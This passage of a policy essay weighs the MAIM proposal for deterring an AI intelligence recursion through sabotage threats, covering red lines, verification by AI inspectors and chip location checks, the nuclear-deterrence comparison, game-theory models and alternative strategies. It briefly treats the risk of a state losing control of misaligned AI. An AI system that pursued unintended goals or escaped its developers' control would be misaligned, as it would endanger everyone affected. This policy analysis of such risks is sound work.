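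The time needed to detect a crossing matters as much as the length of the recursion. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* concluded that models from July 15 had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. That judgment came nearly four months after July 15. During a tenfold recursion, the same delay would cover about three years of progress at the old rate. An intelligence service could be quicker, since METR was writing a careful review rather than raising an alarm, but the service would also have less information.

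### Telling dangerous progress from ordinary progress

Drawing the line earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, would give more warning. Abecassis doubts that this would work, because AI improves at many tasks at once. A company that trains a better programming model for its customers will probably also get a better AI researcher. A line that covered the AI researcher would also have to cover the programming model, leaving little of the ordinary progress that Hendrycks and colleagues want to allow.

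The commenter who defended the paper beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay pointed out that a recursion is an *application* of AI. On this view, the model may be legal, but using thousands of copies of it to develop their successor is not. This distinction answers the objection in principle, because a state can sell a capable model without starting a recursion. But it also makes monitoring harder, because the company could switch the same chips and model from one use to the other without building anything.

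Abilities are also hard to measure in time. Abecassis notes that developers cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities. Abilities also keep growing after the main training run, through further training and through software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks. An inspector who tests a model in January may therefore approve something that is much more capable by June. The Sanders and Casar bill tries to address this by including AI that "can easily be modified" to reach the forbidden level. In principle this solves the problem, but an inspector would then have to judge what others might later do with the model.

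### Whether a line has to be precise

Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, but rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. The law similarly requires people to behave "reasonably" without listing every unreasonable act. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" as an example.

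The comparison with cyberattack has a weakness. Everyone knows when a power grid goes down, and only the response is uncertain. With a recursion, it is also uncertain whether the event has happened. A vague red line also works best on those who can easily stay away from it, as most states can with attacks on power grids. An AI company has a strong commercial reason to go as close to the line as it can, because it gains more from each further step of automation.

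Governments can clarify a vague red line by talking. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to hold continuing discussions about how each would respond to particular developments, and the commenter suggests both official talks and unofficial meetings of experts. If talking fails, they see mild early sabotage as a way to tell the rival, before anyone uses harsher measures, that it has crossed a line.

Covert sabotage doesn't warn a rival about a red line if the rival mistakes it for an ordinary failure. A state that wants to send a warning must either attack more visibly or tell the rival privately what it did. Both options give up some of the secrecy that makes mild sabotage safe, and a misread warning could lead to war.

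### Earlier lines

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating computing power in large datacenters. This line does better on all three conditions. Frontier AI currently needs thousands of advanced chips, so a state building it could hardly avoid crossing the line. Chip factories and large datacenters are hard to hide, and governments can express a limit on computing power as a number.

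An early red line stops useful AI along with dangerous AI. Abecassis accepts that it would delay some of the benefits, since its purpose would be to forestall advanced AI altogether. A computing limit would also have to keep falling as researchers found ways to train the same model with fewer chips. Both countries already have many large datacenters, so a limit strict enough to be effective might require them to shut some down, which governments usually find harder than giving up something they have not built yet.

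Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a line, states could use the same monitoring to enforce earlier lines with a wider margin of safety. The two sides therefore disagree more about which line to start with than about what monitoring to build, because both need a way for states to see what is happening in each other's datacenters.

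### Four ways to watch and stop a project

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a MIRI research agenda, Barnett and Scher (2025) worry that a standoff based on sabotage stays stable only while states can see a great deal of each other's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues hope to improve this visibility by moving from unilateral measures to joint ones.

| | One state alone | States together |
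|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Espionage | Inspection |
| Disabling a project | Sabotage | Shared off-switches |

Unlike espionage, inspection gives an innocent state a way to prove its innocence. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, whose members flew unarmed observation planes over each other's territory to show that nobody was hiding missile deployments. Its two most important members later left, the United States in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Overflights also suit missiles better than AI, because a photograph can reveal a new datacenter but not whether its operator is using the chips to answer customers' questions or to design a new model.

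To learn whether a facility is creating forbidden AI models, someone has to look at its code, which companies and governments most want to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest sending an AI inspector, an idea they call speculative. It would analyze the code and commands on site and report only whether the facility was creating forbidden models. A human inspector could remember trade secrets and pass them on, but an AI that never leaves the building might release nothing except its verdict. The host state and its rival would both have to trust the inspector's software, and each would suspect the other of tampering with it. The host could also show the inspector a harmless set of programs and run the real project somewhere else.

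Location checks on chips would make the last trick harder. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a server sends a chip a message and gets a signed reply within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometers away. Delaying the reply can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that several servers in known places could locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of kilometers, which is enough to identify the country.

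The paper proposes these checks mainly to catch smugglers. Between superpowers, they would help inspectors count chips but not show what the chips were doing. Other features in the paper come closer to showing how chips are used. A chip could be built to connect only to an approved group of other chips, or to train models only with permission. All of these features depend on the chip's manufacturer, so China would have to build them into its own chips too.

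Shared off-switches would let states stop a project without attacking it. States could build them using the chip licenses that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, under which chips would stop working unless they regularly received a fresh cryptographic signature. If each chip needed a signature from both Washington and Beijing, either government could halt the other's AI by withholding its own, including the AI in the other's banks and hospitals. Requiring both governments to consent before the chips stopped would remove that danger, but a state that was racing would refuse. A switch limited to the largest training clusters might be more acceptable, if states could reliably tell those clusters from the rest.

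### Inspection in practice

Hendrycks and Khoja say that research since the original paper gives an "early yet promising picture" of how states could carry out verification. Much about verification was still undecided in May 2025, when Barnett and Scher's open questions included how governments could monitor the computing power they already know about.

METR's work at Anthropic is some of the best practical evidence on verification so far. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), outsiders examined extensive private data and freely published their main conclusions about risk. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose the removal, and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

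This is roughly what Hendrycks and colleagues want from an AI inspector, who would report a conclusion without revealing the secrets behind it. It shows that the arrangement can work when a company invites the inspectors and both are American. But METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a government deciding whether to attack would not learn of such doubts from a simple report of compliance.

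Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations, with access comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. If this becomes normal, governments will have experience of inspection to draw on. They would still face the harder problem of admitting people or software that a rival state trusts.

### The circularity objection

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat is credible only if the state making it can tell when a rival has crossed a red line. If it needs inspections to tell, it cannot use the threat to get them. The only way out Abecassis sees is to threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI until the rival allows inspections. States would have good reason to resist such blackmail, and the threatening state would have to be very suspicious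 of anything it learned that way.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can begin with what each state can do alone and develop into international verification. Espionage provides the first information, which makes the threat of sabotage credible enough to win some transparency. That transparency then makes the threat more precise. The objection succeeds only if a state can see nothing at the start, and rivals can probably see a good deal because most AI companies protect their secrets poorly. But companies are likely to improve their security, so espionage may provide this information for only a few years.

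A government could also say that it will treat any datacenter above a certain size as hostile unless inspectors can enter, instead of threatening to sabotage a recursion. Satellites can find the datacenter, and both sides know when a state refuses entry, so nobody needs an inspection to know that a rival has crossed this line. This is close to the early line that Abecassis prefers, except that a country could keep its large datacenters by opening them to inspectors. But a state may refuse for innocent reasons, such as protecting military secrets or its companies' designs, and the other government would then have to decide whether to attack a project that it knows almost nothing about.

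## Whether the threat would deter, and whether the standoff would be stable

For MAIM to deter, a government that has found a dangerous AI project must still be willing to attack it, and the state running the project must believe that it would. Nuclear deterrence has met similar conditions for decades, so most critics of MAIM have begun by asking how closely it resembles nuclear deterrence.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

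Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made MAD work. A nuclear launch crosses an unmistakable line, the victim can see the missiles coming, and it knows who sent them. Enough of the victim's weapons survive the first strike to retaliate, and they can reach their targets. The weapons stay under their owners' control, and both sides understand all of this in advance.

Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM fails this test's conditions about recognition and mutual understanding, and they are unsure about the rest. Besides unclear red lines, they worry that a state could conceal a project or spread it over many sites, and that AI could imitate another country's coding style so well that the victim of an attack would blame the wrong state. No one knows whether a state could still retaliate after an AI-enabled attack.

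Hendrycks and Khoja object that this test suits deterrence by retaliation. They argue that because MAIM relies on preemption, a state does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, and sabotage can deter without attribution. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

This answers the points about retaliation but not those about visibility and mutual understanding, because a state cannot preempt a project it has not found. Attribution also matters after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja mention Russia as a country with a weak AI program that might resort to preventive war. If Russia sabotaged an American project and Washington blamed Beijing, the United States could retaliate against the wrong country. And Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

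Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because MAD kept the peace by making first strikes futile, while MAIM depends on first strikes that work. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by MAIM's proposers, says that the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly eventually gave way to the stability of MAD. That history fits Mazarr's argument better than theirs, because the American monopoly ended in 1949 when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb, without any sabotage.

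The two superpowers would still have their nuclear forces under MAIM. A state that lost its AI project could still destroy the attacker, which makes a surprise attack less tempting but also makes the threat of sabotage harder to believe.

### What a racing state stands to lose

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr argue in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), the RAND commentary on the original paper, that the threat might fail to deter even if everyone believed it. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, they point out that a state loses its AI program whether it halts development or suffers a maiming attack, so it might as well race and hope that the attack fails.

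A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on punishment. Suppose that restraint is worth 0 to a state and that building superintelligence first is worth *G*. The project succeeds despite sabotage with probability *s*. If it fails, the state also suffers a punishment *P* beyond the loss of the project, such as sanctions. Racing is then worth *sG* − (1 − *s*)*P* on average, so it is a bad bet only if

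*P* > *sG* / (1 − *s*)

With *G* set at 100, the punishment has to exceed these amounts:

| Chance of success despite sabotage | Punishment needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 20% | 25 |
| 40% | 67 |
| 60% | 150 |

If states face no punishment for racing to build superintelligence, any chance of success favors racing. This is a problem for MAIM, which relies mostly on sabotage to deny them success, because the sabotage would have to work every time.

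The calculation leaves out several things that favor restraint. If a state holds back, its rival may do the same. If the rival's restraint is worth 20 to the state, the punishment needed to deter it at a 40% chance of success falls from 67 to 33, and at 10% no punishment is needed. Hardening a project also takes time and money. If that amounts to a loss of 15, a 10% chance of a prize worth 100 is no longer worth pursuing, though hardening may raise the chance of success. A state that succeeds may also lose control of the AI. If the risk of that is 30%, and the state would then lose 300 instead of gaining 100, the expected value of success falls from 100 to −20, and racing is a mistake even without sabotage.

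A state would also give up less by holding back than the RAND objection implies. Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter an intelligence recursion, and a state that avoided one could keep its datacenters, commercial models and AI-assisted research. A state that raced and suffered missile strikes would lose some of these as well as the recursion. Covert tampering with a single training run would do the victim much less damage, so the mildest attacks, which are the easiest to threaten credibly, probably deter least.

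Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could then prevent the attack. A government that believed it could move this fast would think it was likely to succeed, so the threat would do little to deter it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat can still slow a state that races anyway and steer it toward safer methods. If rivals reserve their harshest threats for fully automated research, that state has a reason to keep people in charge of the work. This seems right, provided that rivals can tell fully automated research from research that people direct.

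### Would China attack, and would the United States yield?

In December 2025, Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, put numbers on MAIM as a prediction. Delaney assumes that the United States leads and China is the potential saboteur, and breaks the prediction into three claims, each conditional on the ones before:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
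- China responds with attacks that delay American AI development by at least six months (60%).
- The United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But the second claim already includes the delay, so the same numbers imply a 42% chance of a six-month delay and a 25% chance that the United States also gives way. Deterrence works best when nobody has to attack, and Delaney notes that the United States might decline to race because it expected sabotage, but the second claim counts only delays that attacks cause.

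The best reason to expect China to attack is that its government would be fighting for survival and could not rely on an American promise to leave it alone. Delaney suggests that the United States could specify that its AI must not help overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that the country would accept such a limit.

Fear of nuclear escalation is the best reason to expect China to hold back from sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, under which the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use similar American statements as evidence that a vague threat can deter, which would support MAIM's theory of red lines. If they are right, those statements should also help deter China from a cyberattack that shuts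 down an American datacenter and the power plant beside it, which weakens MAIM's prediction of sabotage.

Existing norms are another obstacle, because training a large model is ordinary business and firing missiles at a datacenter is far outside what states accept from each other. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description fits the bid for dominance, and that sabotage would be self-defense. They expect norms to adapt as they did to MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930. But governments accepted MAD after seeing what a nuclear weapon did to Hiroshima. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that policymakers have no comparable experience of superintelligence and are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Norms are less of a barrier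 to cyberattacks, which states already carry out against each other.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war over harmless-looking activity by a nuclear-armed rival. But they think a government might take the risk to avoid a decisive disadvantage, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI were evidently in an intelligence explosion. However, American spy planes had photographed the missiles, and evidence of an intelligence explosion would probably be much less clear. War over Taiwan could also make a government more willing to attack, since, as Delaney points out, further attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting.

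Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider preventive war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms. They also find that a state is more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from gaining one. These findings count against MAIM, which relies on lagging states being willing to attack the leader, but they do not rule out sabotage short of war.

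As for the third claim, the main reason to expect the United States to yield is that it has much more to lose from a nuclear war than from sharing power with China. Delaney argues that the American public does not prioritize dominance through AI, and that most American aims are compatible with China remaining a great power. China would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange, since continuing to race while sabotaging the United States would invite escalation. A president could avoid appearing to surrender by saying that the country was slowing down because of its own safety concerns.

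The strongest reason to doubt that China's threat would work is that the United States may not have to yield. If it can continue training in hardened datacenters or spread the work over many sites, Chinese attacks may anger it without stopping it. American leaders might also think China was bluffing, since many of its past "final warnings" came to little, or they might refuse to look weak. Escalating gradually could show that China was serious, but each step would also give American hawks another attack to avenge.

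### False alarms

Even if a standoff deters both sides, one of them could attack by mistake. In the RAND commentary, which Mazarr quotes, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr predict that each side would watch the other's AI development with near-paranoid intensity, and they warn of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

Suppose an intelligence service assesses a rival every month, and a recursion is under way in one month out of fifty. The service raises an alarm in nine out of ten months with a recursion, and in one out of twenty months without one. Nearly three-quarters of its alarms would then be false. Requiring stronger evidence would reduce false alarms, but the service would miss more real recursions or detect them later. Actual error rates may be higher than these, since AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress toward superintelligence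 is harder to observe than the MAIM proposal acknowledges.

The escalation ladder should limit the damage, because a government can respond to a doubtful alarm with a mild attack. But covert attacks also create misperceptions. Rendall and colleagues note that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised it. Both sides might then go to war expecting to win.

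Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race for superintelligence carries these dangers. Faulty intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would frighten governments even without MAIM, and an agreed escalation ladder, regular talks and inspections would make mistakes less likely. They are right that governments would be afraid anyway. But a government can choose whether to adopt a policy of attacking on ambiguous evidence, and leaving AI projects vulnerable makes a mistaken attack more damaging. The reply is persuasive if the standoff includes talks and inspections, but much less so if states have only threats.

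Sarah Kreps, in her essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), identifies the long, ambiguous period before AGI as the main source of miscalculation. If she is right, sabotage has a further drawback, because each delay prolongs the period when neither side knows where it stands.

### Models and games

Several researchers have used game theory to study whether rivals would hold back. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, in which each country does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the players end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or preemptive strikes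 to the model makes the rivalry worse, while adding growing shared risks, such as misuse of AI, could make cooperation possible. The model therefore supports the prediction that rivals will sabotage each other, but gives little reason to think that sabotage alone would make them stop racing.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, doubts that shared danger restrains anyone once a race is under way. In the simplest version of Tan's model, the first player to deploy AGI pays a cost *I* and wins a prize *V* if the system is safe, which has probability *π*. If it is unsafe, both players suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. Their expected payoffs are:

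- deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- coming second: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them, leaving a difference of *πV* − *I* however large *D* is.

In an invented example, the prize is 100, the cost is 10, the chance of safety is 50% and the loss from a catastrophe is 200. Deploying first is worth −60 and coming second is worth −100, so a player deploys despite expecting a loss. The player still deploys if the catastrophe is twice as bad, because the payoffs become −160 and −200. Tan calls the range of such cases the "suicide region", which widens as the catastrophe gets worse. Nuclear deterrence is different because a state can avoid the war by refraining from a first strike, so it has more reason to wait when the war would be worse.

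Tan's result assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy. It also leaves out sabotage, which MAIM depends on. Suppose that a waiting player in the example can stop the rival's project with probability *q*, and that this gives both players a payoff of 0. Waiting is then worth −100(1 − *q*), which is better than −60 once *q* exceeds 40%. Sabotage that works often enough could therefore give a state a reason to wait, although this calculation ignores retaliation and the danger of attacking by mistake.

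The timing of an agreement matters too. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon for RAND, models a choice, made before the race begins, about whether to accelerate, whereas the players in Tan's model are already racing. As Tan summarizes the RAND result, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan also finds that verification reduces the pressure to rush early in a race but can cause a sprint at the end, when a state learns that its rival is about to finish and deploys an unsafe system first. Tan proposes sharing the prize, and in the model an equal split removes the incentive to rush.

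Games with human players give some idea of how officials might react. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND exercises in which participants worked through an AI crisis with a simulated US National Security Advisor. Participants who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage argued for a more aggressive response. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which teams play governments and technology companies. Governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to keep the leader from deploying transformative AI. This is what MAIM predicts, but players have less reason to fear retaliation than real leaders do.

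### Strategies that do without the threat

Even if a MAIM standoff would work, governments might not want one. Delaney compares three outcomes: a nuclear war set off by sabotage, a slowdown negotiated between the superpowers, and an American race that China does not try to stop. Someone who thinks superintelligence is nearly impossible to make safe without a long pause might accept some risk of strikes to get that pause, but someone who fears nuclear winter more would not.

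Mazarr proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, which would avoid this choice. The United States and China would formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress. The United States would also watch Chinese AI closely and keep investing so that it did not fall far behind. To make its society and AI industry harder to damage, it would disperse, conceal and defend its AI infrastructure, protect power grids and other critical systems, and prepare to keep operating during disruptions. Mazarr credits the nuclear peace to attackers knowing that their victims could still retaliate, and the strategy aims to restore that condition.

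Resilient Equilibrium gives up the means to stop a dangerous project. That may be acceptable if superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects. But if a recursion gave one country several years of progress in a few months, the other would already have promised not to interfere, and its defenses might not hold. Resilience at home would also do little to prevent a rival from losing control of its AI. Mazarr wants each side to be reassured about the other's intentions, but his strategy includes concealed and hardened datacenters, which Hendrycks and Khoja would expect from a state preparing a bid for dominance.

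Frelinger and Mueller (2026) make a related proposal for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They too would make the AI industry more resilient, and they would develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons evolve. The strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it. Its advantage is that the United States would not have to predict how soon AGI will arrive or which country will reach it first.

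AGI Rideout gives up the chance of a decisive American victory and any means of slowing the race. It also requires defenses to keep pace with weapons that AI may be improving very quickly. This is easier if the two countries stay close in AI capability, so the strategy, like Mazarr's, is most useful when the leader's advantage is small. Hendrycks and colleagues designed MAIM for a lead so large that a country that waited to see the new weapons would be too late to stop them.
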